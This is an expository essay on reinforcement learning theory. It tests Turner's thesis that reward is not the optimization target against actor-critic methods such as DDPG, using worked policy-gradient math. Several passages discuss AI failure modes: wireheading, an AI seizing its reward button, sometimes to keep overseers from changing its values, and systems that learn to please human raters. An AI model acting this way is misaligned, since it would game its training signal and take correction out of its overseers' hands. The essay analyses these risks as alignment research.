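# Does Training an Actor Through a Critic's Gradient Undercut the Claim That Reward Is Not the Optimization Target?

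## The claim that reward is not the optimization target

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the program observes its situation, called the *state*, takes an action, and receives a number, the *reward*. The designers choose the rule that sets the reward. A tidying robot might get 1 whenever a piece of trash lands in the bin and 0 otherwise. A training algorithm then gradually changes the robot's program so that the 1s come more often. Engineers have trained Go-playing programs and robot controllers this way, and they now use it on chatbots too, after first training them to predict text.

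The *policy* is the rule that leads from what the program observes to what it does. Today that rule is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Where a system contains several networks, the one that chooses actions is the *actor*. The *return* is the total reward from some moment onward, normally with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

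Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 35 to the return. The *value* of a state is the average return from following a given policy from that state. The value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the average return from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. In most problems nobody knows these values in advance, so the system estimates them from experience. A network that learns to estimate them is a *critic*. Its output is a forecast of reward, which can be wrong.

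Some algorithms learn values and derive the policy from them by taking the action with the highest estimate, as the deep Q-network (DQN) does. Others adjust the policy's weights directly, in the direction that most improves the objective, as the Harvard lecture notes *Policy Gradient Methods* explain. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the algorithms that popularized reinforcement learning for language models, including PPO and REINFORCE, belong to this policy-gradient family. Separately, model-based methods have or learn a model of how the world responds to actions and can use it to plan ahead, while model-free methods learn from experience without one.

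The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, describes the learner's task as acting "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Readers can easily infer from this that a very capable trained agent will want reward. Such an agent might eventually take control of its own reward signal instead of doing its job, a behavior alignment researchers call *wireheading*.

### Turner's thesis

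The best-known criticism of that step is Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, whose thesis he restated in December 2025. Turner reports that he still held the view he now rejects when he finished his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory.

He first defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that collects a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. In his example, a reward optimizer offered either a pizza that brings no reward or the reward with no pizza takes the reward. During ordinary training, the task and the reward come together, so one cannot tell from a high score which kind of agent training has produced. The definition concerns only the agent's choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally or searching for ways to get it.

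People are a less clear case under this test than one might expect. Turner guesses in a footnote that most of us, unless really hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza than a pizza that gave no pleasure. But he says he does not know how pleasure relates to the reward signals in the brain, so the example is weak evidence.

The title covers two claims. The first is a prediction that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not "intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal", though Turner does expect generally intelligent agents to care about reward somewhat, as a weaker, secondary value. The second is about what reward is. Turner thinks most practitioners read a reward function as a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are. In his view, reward is a reinforcement schedule whose only role is in the calculation that changes the network's weights,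 and he compares it to a chisel that cuts grooves into the agent's cognition. If an engineer deleted the reward function at the end of training, a model-free actor would go on behaving exactly as before.

The claim about the nature of reward does not imply the prediction. A chisel can carve a reward-seeker as well as anything else, and Turner grants that reward can be an agent's optimization target. For the prediction he needs further premises. He sets them out through examples and replies to anticipated questions, and three of them carry most of the weight:

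1. Reward does not by itself create thoughts about reward. It makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.
2. Training that selects for reward selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward.
3. Agents will not explore their way into seizing the reward signal, so training will not strengthen the habit of seizing it.

### How the premises work

Turner's case for the first is again a pizza, this time one eaten with friends. The taste triggers reward, and learning then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it: the shop is nearby, take out the wallet, raise the slice, bite. None of these is about reward. Suppose instead that the eater had been thinking that the pizza would set off his reward circuitry. Learning would then strengthen that thought, and repetition would push him toward caring about reward for its own sake. So the premise has a condition built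 into it. What training strengthens depends on what is already going on in the agent, and Turner's bet is that an agent putting trash in a bin is mostly processing trash and bins. (In his original wording reward reinforced the computations that came before it; he withdrew that as a general statement in November 2022.)

Turner uses a parallel to argue against assuming that an agent will think about reward from the start. If the robot does its tidying in a blue room, the wall is blue every time the robot gets reward, yet nobody worries that it will learn to put trash away *in order that the wall be blue*. Turner sees no better reason to single out reward. The parallel is weaker than it looks, because changing the reward would alter the updates and changing the wall's colour would not. Still, it puts the burden of proof where Turner wants it, on whoever claims that thoughts of reward will be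 present early enough for training to strengthen them. He has since qualified this argument for language models, which have already learned a great deal from text when reinforcement learning begins.

Turner uses the premise about selection to answer the objection that training selects agents that get high reward and so must produce agents that aim at it. He replies that the same reasoning would imply that humans, whom evolution selected for genetic fitness, try to maximize the number of their genes in later generations, which they do not. He then gives a clearer example, in which an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its world. Selecting for reward is then equally selecting for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects, and the score does not favour an agent that cares about the reward itself.

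In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued that an agent that understands the world well and picks the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outscore an agent that merely tries to complete the task, so gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, should tend to find it. This advantage would vanish only if reward and task matched perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of a system trained on human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out what will please the rater. Steven Byrnes, who works on how brain-like learning algorithms acquire goals, answered that training need not produce the agent with the slightly higher score, since other features of training, such as penalties that favour some networks over others, can outweigh the difference.

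Christiano's objection seriously weakens the premise as stated. "Just as strongly" is true in Turner's world with one red object, but reward signals used in practice are rarely that clean. The reply to the retort still holds, though. Showing that training selected an agent for its reward does not show that the agent aims at reward.

The remaining issue is exploration. Turner imagines a human who trains the tidying robot by pressing a button whenever trash goes into the bin. The robot eventually becomes clever enough to understand that the button causes the updates to its own network. Turner sees no reason why it should then press the button itself, since all its past training strengthened dealing with trash. A robot that cares about clean rooms also has a reason to avoid the button, because it can foresee that pressing it would turn it into a robot that cares about button-pressing and leaves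 the rooms dirty. Most other goals would give it the same reason. Turner thinks this is why people who know what cocaine does to its users mostly avoid it.

The argument holds only if the robot doesn't stumble on the button before it is smart enough to foresee the consequences. Turner accepts this and advises keeping the button out of reach until then. His collaborator Quintin Pope pointed out another gap, which is that an AI might well want control of the button to stop anyone from using it to change its values. Pope correctly classed this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, but the overseer could lose control of the button either way.

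### Where reward is the target

Turner names a case in which his conclusion fails. *Value iteration* is an algorithm that keeps a table with one value estimate for every state and improves the table by repeated sweeps. Each sweep replaces the entry for a state with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state:

V(s) ← maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

Suppose a drug worth a single reward of 100 lies ten steps from home, and pizza at home brings a reward of 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, staying home is worth 10. Each sweep of the table carries the drug's value one step further, discounted to 90, then 81, and finally about 35 at home. The policy chooses the action with the highest estimate, so the agent heads for the drug. Under the conditions of the convergence theorems, the algorithm is guaranteed to end with a policy that is optimal for the reward function,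 whatever that function favours.

Turner answers that real agents do not meet the conditions, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. He concludes that nobody will build general agents that explore this way, and that the theorems do not apply to real general agents "even in spirit". He also sets aside AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to plan for maximum reward, because he knows of no real training method that has it as a limit.

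His reasoning about value iteration conflates computing a state's value with visiting that state. In its textbook form, the algorithm does not explore. It is given the rules of the environment and updates the value of every state in its table, including states no agent has visited. It chooses the drug because the table has a correct value for the drug state, even though no agent has been there.

### How far the claim reaches

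In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Byrnes agreed with most of the essay but proposed softening its claim that the agent won't try to maximize reward to "won't *necessarily*". He saw no argument that categorically ruled out an agent trying to maximize reward. He was also reluctant to generalize about reinforcement learning agents, because reinforcement learning is a way of posing problems, and the algorithms that solve them are too diverse for general claims.

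Adding "necessarily" to "will not" turns a forecast about trained agents into the weaker claim that one cannot infer an agent's goal from the signal that trained it. The points about thoughts and selection support the weaker claim well. The forecast also depends on exploration and on Turner's guess about what early agents think about, so the arguments justify only Byrnes's version. Turner himself moves between the two, writing that nobody can rule out agents that strongly value reward, but also that such agents are not the overdetermined default. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favourably, later wished he had stressed that reward-seeking behaviour is fully compatible with its main point.

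The other open question is which algorithms the claim covers. Turner wrote in 2022 that the choice of algorithm "might matter" for his prediction about agents' goals, and that some algorithm might train reward optimizers. On 18 September 2023 he added a note at the top of the essay limiting it to "the model-free policy gradient setting, including algorithms like PPO and REINFORCE". This excludes planning algorithms such as tree search, in which a program looks ahead through possible moves and compares where they lead. Turner has agreed that tree search does optimize reward.

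Turner's note does not settle the status of a large group of methods that train an actor through a critic. The leading example is DDPG (*deep deterministic policy gradient*). Its critic learns from rewards to estimate Q(s, a). The algorithm then computes how that estimate would change if the actor's action shifted slightly, and adjusts the actor's weights to move the action in the direction that raises the estimate. DDPG learns no model of the environment, and "policy gradient" is in its name. A chart in MIT lecture slides, borrowed from OpenAI's teaching materials, groups DDPG and its relatives TD3 and SAC with PPO among the model-free methods. Read literally, the note covers all of them.

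Yet the two algorithms Turner names, REINFORCE and PPO, take an action the actor chose and make it more or less likely according to a single number. PPO usually has a critic, but only to help compute that number. Turner's pizza and trash stories describe this kind of learning, in which something happens, reward follows, and the behaviour becomes more common. In DDPG, by contrast, the actor's update contains no reward. The reward trains the critic, and the critic's slope trains the actor. That slope can point toward an action that nobody has tried.

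Does training an actor through its critic's gradient make the actor pursue the critic's output, or does that output only shape the actor's weights? If the actor does come to pursue the critic's output, has reward become the optimization target after all?

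## How score-function and pathwise updates change an actor

REINFORCE and DDPG both change the actor's weights so that its actions will score higher, but they get their scores from different places and use them differently. The *evaluator*, which scores the actor's actions during training, can be the return that followed an action, a learned critic, or a differentiable reward model. The *estimator* is the formula that turns those scores into a weight update. Turner's note names whole algorithms, each of which combines an evaluator with an estimator. Testing whether a critic's gradient does something to an actor that ordinary reward cannot requires varying the two separately.

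### Two derivations from one average

Take a single state and hold it fixed. In that state the policy, with weights θ, draws an action a with probability density π_θ(a), and the evaluator assigns it a score f(a). The average score is

J(θ) = ∫ π_θ(a) f(a) da

Each training step moves the weights slightly along the gradient ∇_θJ, which gives the rate at which J changes with each weight. In most problems the integral can't be computed, so algorithms estimate the gradient from sampled actions. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys these methods and derives both the score-function and pathwise estimators.

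The score-function derivation starts from the fact that the weights appear only in π_θ(a). The score of a given action stays the same when the weights change. Differentiating therefore gives

∇_θJ = ∫ f(a) ∇_θπ_θ(a) da

This is not yet an average over the policy's own actions, because ∇_θπ_θ has taken the place of π_θ. The rule for differentiating a logarithm fixes that. Since ∇_θ log π_θ = ∇_θπ_θ / π_θ, one can replace ∇_θπ_θ with π_θ ∇_θ log π_θ and get

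∇_θJ = E[ f(a) ∇_θ log π_θ(a) ]

where E stands for the average over actions the policy draws. An algorithm can now draw an action, look up its score, and multiply that score by the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the action more likely. Statisticians call ∇_θ log π_θ the score function, which is an unlucky name, since it has nothing to do with the evaluator's score. A *score-function update* makes a sampled action more or less likely in proportion to one number. The algorithm needs no formula for f, so a video game or a human rater can serve as the evaluator.

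Subtracting a constant b, the *baseline*, from every score makes the individual estimates less noisy and leaves the average update unchanged. The average doesn't change because the probabilities always add up to one, so ∇_θ log π_θ averages to zero, and so does b times it. For the same reason, if a critic overrates every action in a state by the same amount, the average update stays the same. The critic's errors mislead the actor only when they differ from one action to another.

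The pathwise derivation gets the weights out of the probabilities first. To draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a program can draw noise ε from a standard normal distribution and then compute a = μ + σε. The weights determine μ and perhaps σ, while the noise does not depend on them. So the action becomes an ordinary function of the weights and the noise, and the chain rule applies inside the average:

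∇_θJ = E[ ∇_a f(a) · ∇_θ a ]

The first factor, ∇_a f(a), is the evaluator's slope, or how the score would change if the action shifted slightly. The second is how the action shifts when the actor's weights change. A *pathwise update* multiplies the two, which carries the evaluator's slope back to those weights.

Pathwise updates work only if the evaluator has a useful slope. The tidying robot's reward is flat almost everywhere, with a jump at the edge of the bin, so its gradient gives the robot no direction for improvement. A learned critic can get around this because a neural network is differentiable even when the reward has jumps. Actions must also vary continuously, because a choice between separate options can't be changed by a small amount. The score-function estimator doesn't have this limit, as *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*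 (2026) points out, so it suits language models that pick one token at a time.

### Why the two agree on average

Both derivations begin with the same J, so with the same evaluator they must end at the same gradient. For a normal policy one can watch it happen. Raising the mean μ slides the whole bell curve to the right without changing its shape, so the density changes with μ exactly as it changes with a, with the opposite sign: ∂π/∂μ = −∂π/∂a. Integration by parts then gives

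∫ f(a) ∂π/∂μ da = −∫ f(a) ∂π/∂a da = ∫ ∇_a f(a) π(a) da

The boundary terms disappear because the bell curve falls to zero far from its mean. The left side is the average score-function update, and the right side is the average pathwise update. In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) state the result for any policy that adds noise of a fixed shape to a mean action, and credit it to earlier work by Fairbank and Alonso.

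The score-function and pathwise updates are equal on average only if they use the same states and the same differentiable evaluator, and the evaluator stays fixed while the actor takes its step. Under those conditions, with a critic as the evaluator, following the critic's slope and making well-scored actions more likely push the weights in the same direction on average. The slope alone therefore can't explain why the critic's output would become the actor's goal under one update but not the other, which weakens one answer to the question about DDPG. A real difference would have to come from using a critic instead of real returns, or from something that an average over single steps hides. Noise is a candidate, since two runs with the same average step can end up on different peaks of an evaluator that has several.

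### A worked example

In an example with one state and one step, the reward for action a is −(a − 1)². The best action is 1, with a reward of 0. The policy is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mean that starts at 0, and the mean is the only trainable weight. The average reward at the start, −1.25, serves as the baseline.

Suppose the policy draws the actions 0.5 and −0.5, one standard deviation to either side of its mean. For a normal distribution, the score function with respect to the mean is (a − μ)/σ², which is 4a here. The action 0.5 has reward −0.25, which is 1 above the baseline, so it gives a gradient estimate of 1 × 2 = 2. The action −0.5 has reward −2.25, which is 1 below the baseline, so it gives −1 × −2 = 2. Making the good action more likely and making the bad action less likely therefore raise the mean by the same amount.

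The pathwise update uses the slope of the reward, −2(a − 1), which is 1 at a = 0.5 and 3 at a = −0.5. Shifting the mean shifts the action one for one, so these slopes are the gradient estimates, and their average is again 2.

If we replace the reward with a critic whose error is 2a, the critic predicts −(a − 1)² + 2a = 3 − (a − 2)². This curve has the same shape as the reward but peaks at a = 2 instead of a = 1. The critic's average output at the start is still −1.25, so the baseline can stay the same.

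| Evaluator | Estimator | At a = 0.5 | At a = −0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | Score-function | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| True reward | Pathwise | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Critic with error 2a | Score-function | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Critic with error 2a | Pathwise | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The critic's error affects both estimators equally. If the critic stays fixed, both move the actor's mean to 2, where the critic's slope is zero. The critic predicts 3 there, but the true reward is −1, no better than the reward for action 0, where training started. Training on sampled rewards would have moved the mean to 1.

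In practice the critic keeps learning. Once the actor's mean is near 2, the actor tries actions around 2 and receives rewards near −1, far below the critic's prediction of 3. A quadratic critic can fit the rewards in this example exactly, so refitting it removes the error. Its slope at 2 becomes −2, and the actor moves back toward 1. Between refits, however, the actor follows the critic, and reward affects the actor only through the next refit.

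### Noise and information per sample

The two estimators differ a good deal in variance. In the example with the true reward, the score-function estimate with the baseline has a variance of 10.5 over the actions the policy might draw, and the pathwise estimate has a variance of 1. Without the baseline, the score-function variance is 21.75. The action 0.5 then gives an estimate of −0.5, which pushes the actor away from a better-than-average action because rewards in this problem are never positive. The action −0.5 gives 4.5, and the average estimate is still 2.

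Mohamed and colleagues compare the estimators on the same kind of cost, a quadratic function under a normal distribution, and find the same ordering. They also explain why the gap tends to widen with the number of action dimensions. When the cost is a sum of D separate terms, the variance of the score-function estimate grows with D², because the update for every weight is multiplied by the whole sum, including terms that the weight does not influence. The pathwise estimator differentiates through the sum, which removes those terms. The bound on its variance depends on how steep the cost function can get and does not grow with the number of dimensions. However, when they made the cost function sharper, the pathwise variance rose above the score-function variance. A critic whose values change abruptly would therefore give very erratic gradients.

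The two updates also differ in how much information the actor gets from one sample. After a single action, a score-function update has one number, which can only push the actor toward or away from the deviation it happened to try. Gurumurthy, Manchester and Kolter (2023), in *Practical Critic Gradient based Actor Critic for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a directional derivative along the sampled transition, in contrast to the full derivative that a critic supplies. For a simulated humanoid with 152 muscle controls, a differentiable critic gives a slope for each control at once. These slopes introduce bias because they are only as accurate as the critic.

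Both updates sample actions for convenience, and for some policies an algorithm can avoid sampling. In *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning*, Ciosek and Whiteson (2018) integrate over the actions instead of using the one the actor drew, and they work out the integral for normal policies with quadratic critics. The worked example is such a case, so their method would give 2 directly, with no variance from the choice of action.

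### From one state to many

In a task with many steps, the actor's weights also affect which states it reaches. One might expect the gradient to need a term for that. The *policy gradient theorem*, which Richard Sutton and colleagues proved in 1999, shows that it does not:

∇_θJ = E[ ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) Q^π(s, a) ]

The average is over the states and actions that the current policy produces, with later states weighted less. Q^π is the true value of an action under that policy. This is the one-state score-function formula with Q^π as the evaluator.

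Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved the counterpart for an actor that picks a single action μ_θ(s) in each state with no randomness. Researchers had previously thought that such a gradient did not exist, or that computing it required a model of the environment. If the environment and the policy are smooth enough, the *deterministic policy gradient theorem* holds:

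∇_θJ = E[ ∇_θμ_θ(s) · ∇_aQ^μ(s, a) ], with the slope taken at a = μ_θ(s)

The deterministic policy gradient is the pathwise formula without noise, and it needs no term for how the mix of visited states changes with the policy. Silver and colleagues proved that the ordinary policy gradient converges to it as the policy's randomness shrinks to zero. This result supports classifying DDPG, which is based on the deterministic gradient, as a policy-gradient method.

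In the example, shrinking the policy's standard deviation leaves the average update at 2. The pathwise estimates cluster more tightly around 2, but the variance of the score-function estimates never falls below 8, even with the average reward as baseline. If the actor is fully deterministic, a score-function update has no different actions to compare, because the actor always takes the same one.

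### The critic in place of the true value

The theorem contains Q^μ, the true value, which nobody has. Algorithms put a critic Q_w in its place, where w stands for the critic's own weights. Silver and colleagues warn that the result need not follow the true gradient and may not even point uphill. They then ask what kind of critic would leave the update exactly right, and give two conditions, which together make a critic *compatible* with the actor:

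1. At the actor's action, the critic's slope has the form ∇_aQ_w(s, a) = ∇_θμ_θ(s)ᵀw. The slope is thus linear in w, and it can vary only in the ways in which the actor's weights can move its action.
2. The weights w make the average squared gap between the critic's slope and the true slope as small as possible.

A critic that meets both conditions can be wrong about values and even about individual slopes. The errors that remain cancel out in the average that the actor uses. Critics of this form are straight lines in the action, added to an estimate of the state's value:

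Q_w(s, a) = (a − μ_θ(s))ᵀ ∇_θμ_θ(s)ᵀ w + V(s)

A linear critic's value estimates diverge to positive or negative infinity as actions get larger, so it cannot predict the value of distant actions. Silver and colleagues recommend it only for judging which small changes to an action would help.

The critic with error 2a violates the second condition. At the actor's mean of 0 the true slope is 2, so a compatible critic would have w = 2, but this critic's slope is 4. Ordinary training does not guarantee that the condition holds, because it fits the critic to values rather than slopes. A critic can closely match the values at the actions in the data and still have the wrong slope between them, since a small ripple in its curve can produce a large error in slope.

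Score-function updates have a similar pair of compatibility conditions, and Silver and colleagues note that an algorithm meeting both is equivalent to one that uses no critic, much like REINFORCE. A critic can therefore move the actor's updates away from those that real returns would produce only if it violates at least one of these conditions. Critics in deep reinforcement learning routinely do so because they are neural networks trained to predict values.

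### One training step in four algorithms

REINFORCE is the simplest score-function method. The actor samples actions from its current policy for one episode. For each step t, the algorithm computes the return G_t and changes the actor's weights by a small multiple of (G_t − b) ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t). It computes this update directly from the rewards, with no learned network other than the actor unless the designer uses one as the baseline b.

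PPO makes better use of each batch of experience. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, have several copies of the actor act in parallel for a fixed number of steps. The program then estimates the *advantage* Â of each action taken, meaning how much better it turned out than the critic's forecast for that state. Next it takes many gradient steps on the same batch. To keep these from going too far, it uses the ratio ρ between the new and the old probability of the action and maximizes the average of

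min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

where "clip" holds ρ inside the given range. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a good action by more than 20 percent earns nothing further. At the first of these steps, when ρ = 1, the gradient is just the score-function update with Â as the score. Clipping mattered a great deal on the seven simulated robot tasks that Schulman and colleagues tried. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any such restraint.

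In DDPG the actor's action is deterministic, and the program adds noise to it so that the robot tries something different now and then. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, store every transition, consisting of state, action, reward and next state, in a large memory called the replay buffer. After each step in the environment, the program draws a random batch from the buffer. For each stored transition it computes a target for the critic,

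y = r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′))

where Q′ and μ′ are copies of the critic and actor that change only slowly, which keeps the targets steady. It adjusts the critic to bring Q(s, a) closer to y for the stored action. Then it turns to the actor, and for each state in the batch it takes the critic's slope at the action the actor would choose *now*, multiplies it by the gradient of that action in the weights, and moves the actor accordingly.

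That last operation does not use the stored action. The batch comes from older versions of the policy, so its mix of states differs from the one in the theorem. Lillicrap and colleagues also acknowledge that using neural networks removes the guarantee of convergence, but they still obtained good policies on more than 20 simulated physics tasks.

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduces SAC, which also changes the objective. It adds a bonus to the task reward for the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how random its choices are. With a weight α on entropy, the best policy for a given critic draws each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), so good actions are likely and mediocre ones remain possible. In the worked example with α = 0.5, the best policy is a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5, the same as before. Its mean is 1 with the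 correct critic and 2 with the faulty one.

A SAC step resembles a DDPG step. The program stores a transition, draws a batch from the buffer, and trains the critic on targets that include the entropy term. The actor then produces a fresh action from random noise, and the program updates the actor pathwise, using the critic's slope times the gradient of that action, plus the gradient of the entropy term. Because the noise varies, the actor's updates average the critic's slope over a neighbourhood, whereas DDPG uses the slope at a single point. This averaging smooths out narrow ripples in the critic but doesn't remove a broad tilt like 2a.

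### Estimators and evaluators in a table

The four algorithms can be sorted by where the scores come from and how the actor uses them. The one unfamiliar combination is a pathwise update with sampled returns. A sampled return is a number and has no slope, so the slope must come from something else. *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients* (Heess, Wayne and colleagues, 2015) gets it from a learned model of how the next state depends on the present state and action. The paper's SVG(∞) algorithm has no critic. It records a real trajectory, then works backward through it, using the model to calculate how a change in each action would have changed all the later rewards. Another variant, SVG(0), uses a critic and no model, which is DDPG's method with a stochastic policy.

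| | Score-function update | Pathwise update |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled return | REINFORCE; GRPO; PPO with λ = 1 over whole episodes | SVG(∞) |
| Learned critic | Actor-critic methods that use Q_w as the score; in part, PPO with λ < 1 | DDPG; TD3; SAC; SVG(0) |

GRPO is an algorithm for language models that scores each answer by comparing its reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. The parameter λ controls how PPO computes its advantages.

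Moving down a column changes what the actor learns from, while moving along a row with the same evaluator changes only the noise and information in each update. DDPG and REINFORCE are in opposite corners, so they differ in both respects. SVG(∞) avoids critic errors but depends on its model. When Heess and colleagues shrank the model's network in a swimming task, SVG(∞)'s performance fell sharply, while SVG(1), which looks one step ahead with the model and then relies on a critic, still worked.

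PPO's split position needs some explanation, because PPO is one of the two algorithms Turner names as covered by his claim. Its critic V estimates the value of states, and the advantage combines the critic's one-step surprises:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

An error in V(s_t) acts like a baseline, shifting the scores of all actions in that state equally, and does no harm on average. An error in V(s_{t+1}) can favor some actions over others, because different actions lead to different next states. Suppose the critic overrates one of these states by 10, with γ = 0.9. At λ = 0, the advantage of the action that led there is 9 too high, and PPO makes that action more likely without any reward to justify it. At higher λ, later terms of the sum cancel more of the error, so the excess is only 0.45 at λ = 0.95 and zero at λ = 1. *High-Dimensional Continuous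 Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) gives the general rule that with λ = 1 the accuracy of V does not affect the average gradient estimate, while a smaller λ reduces noise but introduces bias wherever V is inaccurate. Even with λ = 1, PPO as Schulman and colleagues describe it still relies on V, because it stops after a fixed number of steps and uses V to estimate the rest of the return.

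Critic error therefore has some effect on ordinary PPO's updates, though usually much less than on DDPG's. If a learned critic's influence on the actor were enough to put an algorithm outside the scope of Turner's claim, most uses of PPO would be partly outside it too.

### Pathwise updates without old data

For years, the choice of estimator went together with the choice of training data. PPO and its relatives use score-function updates and are *on-policy*, meaning that they learn only from what the current actor has just done. DDPG and SAC use pathwise updates and are *off-policy*, meaning that they reuse old experience from the buffer. More recently, Gurumurthy and colleagues trained an actor on-policy through its critic's slope, running many simulated copies of the environment at once to get enough variety. On the humanoid with 152 muscle controls, their method converged four to five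 times faster than PPO. They had to add slow-moving averages of the critic and the actor, because a few bad updates could otherwise make the policy collapse and spoil the data for the next critic.

In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (REPPO), Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025) start with an illustration close to the worked example. They trained four normal distributions to find the high point of a two-dimensional test function, sampling five points per update. One used score-function updates, one used the function's true slope, and two used the slopes of small neural networks that had learned the function, one from 1,024 points and the other from only 32. The score-function version was erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The pathwise versions were steady, even with the poorly trained network, but steady updates can still lead to the wrong place if the slope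 is inaccurate. Voelcker and colleagues conclude that the method needs either the true slope or a strong learned substitute. They also note that smaller steps make the score-function version more reliable but require more computation.

A second experiment tests the table's two rows and columns more directly. Voelcker and colleagues replaced REPPO's pathwise update with a score-function update that used the same learned Q as the score. In another version, they used PPO's clipped objective and advantages instead. Across 23 simulated control tasks, using the learned Q gave a strong improvement over the clipped version, and the score-function variant worked well enough for them to propose it for policies that do not allow pathwise updates. This suggests that much of REPPO's gain over PPO comes from its evaluator. The comparison is imperfect because the clipped version also has to reweight its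 samples as the policy changes, which adds noise.

The full method reached about 33 percent higher normalized returns than PPO in similar computing time. About 80 percent of its runs reached 90 percent of the top score and stayed there, about 40 percentage points more than with PPO. For games with a small set of discrete moves, Voelcker and colleagues use a version that averages the critic's score over all available moves, weighted by the policy's probabilities, so it needs neither sampling nor the critic's gradient with respect to the action.

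REPPO also limits how far each round of training can move the policy. Voelcker and colleagues explain that the critic's estimate is accurate only where the previous policy has supplied data. Outside that region the critic still has a gradient, and a pathwise update will follow it.

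## Whether updates strengthen only what was tried and rewarded

Turner's account of reinforcement does not easily explain an update that follows the critic's gradient toward actions the actor has never tried. If training strengthens only what led to reward, it can't strengthen a behaviour that never occurs. The account claims both that an update strengthens the computations that produced the action and that it strengthens only what the agent has done. The first claim fails even for REINFORCE. The second holds fairly well for REINFORCE but fails for DDPG.

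### Which weights get the credit

REINFORCE's update, a score multiplied by ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s), doesn't record how the network arrived at the action. A weight gets a large share of the update if raising it would make the action more likely, whether or not it influenced the choice.

Suppose the tidying robot can either pick up the object in front of it or roll past. Its log-odds of picking the object up are

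z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ is 1 when the camera detects trash and x₂ is 1 when the wall is blue. At the start w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0, so the robot ignores the wall and picks up trash with probability 0.88. It picks up a can in the blue room and receives a reward of 1. For both weights, the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − 0.88 = 0.12, so both rise by the same amount. The wall contributed nothing to the decision, yet the robot is now slightly more inclined to pick things up in blue rooms.

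In a white room, x₂ is 0, so the update leaves w₂ unchanged. In deeper networks, a weight's gradient also depends on other weights. If a signal x passes through two weights in a row, u and v, it contributes u·v·x to the output, so the gradient for u is proportional to v·x and the gradient for v is proportional to u·x. When both weights are zero, neither changes, and the circuit never starts to form. When v is already 1 and u is 0, the update strengthens u. Training can therefore connect a feature that the network already computes for another purpose to an action that feature has never influenced.

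A prediction of reward could be such a feature, and Turner corrected himself on this point. He originally argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents that don't think about reward before they get it won't become reward optimizers, since credit assignment would have no thoughts of reward to reinforce. On 15 November 2022 he added a note to the essay saying that the claim that reward reinforces the computations before it is "not true in general". He now says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. He also replaced the sentence about agents that don't think about reward, and grants that credit assignment could connect an expectation that pizza will be rewarding to the motor routine for eating it, and so create a new motivation. He calls this "only one possible direction of value formation", and he thinks the most direct route to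 a reward optimizer starts from an agent that already decides on the basis of reward.

The correction replaces a claim of impossibility with a judgment about which route is easiest. But elsewhere in the essay, Turner still writes that reward reinforces the "computations which lead to it", and he still says the robot is indifferent to the button because training never reinforced thoughts about the button's effect.

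Turner defends the weaker judgment in a footnote. Updates depend on the weights a network already has, and he expects training to extend existing concepts more easily than it builds new ones. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can learn to run from large furry animals in general. Christiano challenged this in the comments, asking why, if training strengthens only existing lines of thought, the language model GPT-3 came to deal with the meanings of words instead of just the statistical associations between them.

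Turner replied with the example of a maze. A batch of updates strengthens turning right when the exit is on the right, but not when a wall is there. The network must therefore learn to tell exits from walls, but nothing in the maze requires it to represent the register where the computer stores the reward. This argument is better than the one he withdrew because it depends on which features separate good actions from bad ones and does not assume that those features already exist. But in Finnveden's example of a system trained on human ratings, predicting what will please the rater separates high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones better than the task itself does, so by Turner's reasoning, training should build features about the rating.

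### Credit for actions nobody took

The claim about behaviour still holds after the correction, but in a narrower form. As a comment on *towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization* puts it, credit assignment can accurately reinforce only what it gets feedback on, because the feedback for a different choice is unknown. REINFORCE with sampled returns can score an action only after it has been taken.

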